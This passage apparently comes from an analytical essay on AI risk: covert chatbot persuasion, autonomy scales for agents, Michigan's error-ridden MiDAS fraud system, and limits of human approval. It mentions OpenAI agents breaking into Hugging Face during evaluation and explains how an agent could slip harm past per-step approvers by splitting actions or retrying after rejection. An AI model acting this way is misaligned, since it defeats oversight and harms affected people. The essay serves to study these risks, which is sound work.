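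The covert chatbot could write at any length, but it had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the strong effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. That may be right, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect.

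These results are hard to compare with the experiments on live feeds. Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034 and one open conversation by 0.36. The chatbots were instructed to argue about one policy, whereas X's ranker promoted engagement and shifted opinions on several subjects as a side effect. The control groups also differed, since people with a chronological feed still see plenty of politics. And the size of a standard deviation depends on how widely a group's answers to a given question vary. A fair comparison would test a ranker and a chatbot on the same people, with the same policy and the same instruction, as Salvi and colleagues did for books.

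### Levels of autonomy

A system's range of outputs matters less if someone reads each output before it takes effect. Engineers have long had scales for how independently a system acts. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines, and adopts a newer five-level scale.

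Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed the newer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. The last column applies the levels to an imaginary office that looks for fraud in benefit claims.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | In a benefits office |
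|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything and the agent acts on command | An official investigates and asks the software to look up wages |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work | Each checks part of a claim, and the official can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | The software investigates and asks about unclear points |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations | The software decides, but an official must approve large penalties |
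| 5 | Observer | The user can only monitor | The software decides and issues the penalties |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent can still ask for approval before every action. Their example of high autonomy with little agency is a program whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background without supervision.

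The scale leaves out the people affected by the software's decisions. Someone claiming benefits, for example, doesn't use the software but can appeal its decision, and at the fifth level that appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud, sometimes with staff involved and sometimes without. According to Government Technology, the system decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. A document published by the Maryland General Assembly reports that a fraud finding carried a penalty of 400 per cent of the disputed amount, and that the state could collect directly from people's wages and tax refunds.

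The state later reviewed many of the findings, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of those in the first review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the exact counts. The figures for cases with some staff involvement come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published about halfway through a second review.

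| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Findings overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93.5% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

Findings that involved staff were wrong nearly half the time, about half as often as those that didn't. It's hard to tell from this how many errors the staff caught. If both groups of cases started with the same share of false accusations, and staff approved every genuine case, they must have rejected about 94 per cent of the false ones to bring the share down to 47.5 per cent. But if staff were given stronger cases and approved them all, they caught no errors. The agency could have settled this by sending randomly chosen cases to staff and recording how many they rejected.

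Staff could easily make one of the main errors themselves. In 72 per cent of the reversals in the second review, the agency had originally averaged wages from quarterly records. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week. The person then appears to have been working while claiming, and an official who trusts the average will confirm the accusation.

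Sources disagree about the number of victims. Government Technology reports about 20,000 false accusations from the period without human backup, while the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports about 40,000 people wrongly accused. The Maryland document counts 40,195 findings made by algorithm alone, 85 per cent of them wrong. All three sources indicate tens of thousands of errors, which were slow to be corrected. The state stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, and people waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

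MiDAS is a better example of error than of misalignment, since much of the trouble came from faulty wage calculations. But it shows how much harm one-bit outputs can do when they take effect automatically. Michigan could have found the problem without having staff review every case. At an error rate of 93 per cent, a careful check of 20 findings after the first month would have turned up about 19 mistakes.

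Human review has also failed in other ways. Doctors using the health-risk score that predicted costs corrected little of its bias. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite problem in a trial where caseworkers for unemployed people largely ignored a tool's recommendations. They also describe a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67 per cent of the patients who had it while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Doctors can dismiss false alerts, but reviewing the alerts won't reveal the patients the system missed.

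### Agents with tools

MiDAS made the same kind of decision repeatedly. A language-model agent that runs code, sends messages and changes files does something different at each step, and each step affects what it can do next. OpenAI was evaluating agents of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Limiting an agent's options at each step doesn't necessarily limit what it can do over many steps. An agent with only 32 commands has 5 bits of choice per step, but 500 bits over a hundred steps. A person who approves each command separately may let the agent copy a customer list into a folder and, an hour later, make that folder public. Each command looks harmless on its own, as each half of the message from Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles would.

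A person who approves an agent's actions faces the same problem as the Scientist AI's Predictor, because the agent can keep trying. Suppose an approver catches 90 per cent of harmful proposals. If a loan model wrongly denies someone a loan, the approver reviews that decision once and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the error. An agent can respond to each rejection by proposing another way to do the same thing. If the approver's mistakes are independent, the agent has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Human approval therefore protects less well against a persistent agent than against a scoring system, even if the approver is equally careful with both.

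The difference comes from what the agent does after a refusal, not from its text output. A program that reworded rejected loan applications and resubmitted them to the same official until one passed would have the same advantage, even if the decision was still yes or no.

### What autonomy changes

A rough way to separate the effects of autonomy and output size is to write

expected harm = chance of misalignment × average harm per action × number of actions before someone stops the system

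This oversimplifies by treating every action of a misaligned system as equally harmful, but it shows where each factor belongs. Autonomy mainly increases the number of actions. Letting a finished model act without review doesn't change its parameters, so it can't change what the model learned to pursue. In Michigan, autonomy made the harm more severe mostly by delaying correction, as false findings accumulated at more than 900 a month without human backup.

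Output size mainly affects how much harm each action can do, because a system with more options is more likely to have a very damaging one. It can also delay correction, since an official can check a score against a file faster than they can check a long report full of plausible claims. Output type therefore has some effect even when two systems have the same formal level of autonomy. Someone who approves a one-line score and someone who approves a 300-word argument from an AI are both approvers on Feng and colleagues' scale, but the second is under much more pressure to agree.

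Autonomy can affect the chance of misalignment indirectly. A company that wants an agent to work alone for hours will probably train it on long tasks and reward the final result, and may keep updating it based on how well it performs in use. With either practice, training rewards a wider range of consequences, but a company could do either and still make the agent ask before acting. An unsupervised agent may also encounter a distribution shift that exposes a misgeneralized goal it already had.

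Only approval in advance can prevent harm from an irreversible action, because a system that is corrected afterwards has already acted at least once. The one-bit program that controls the dam therefore needs closer supervision than a chatbot that drafts letters for someone to read and sign.
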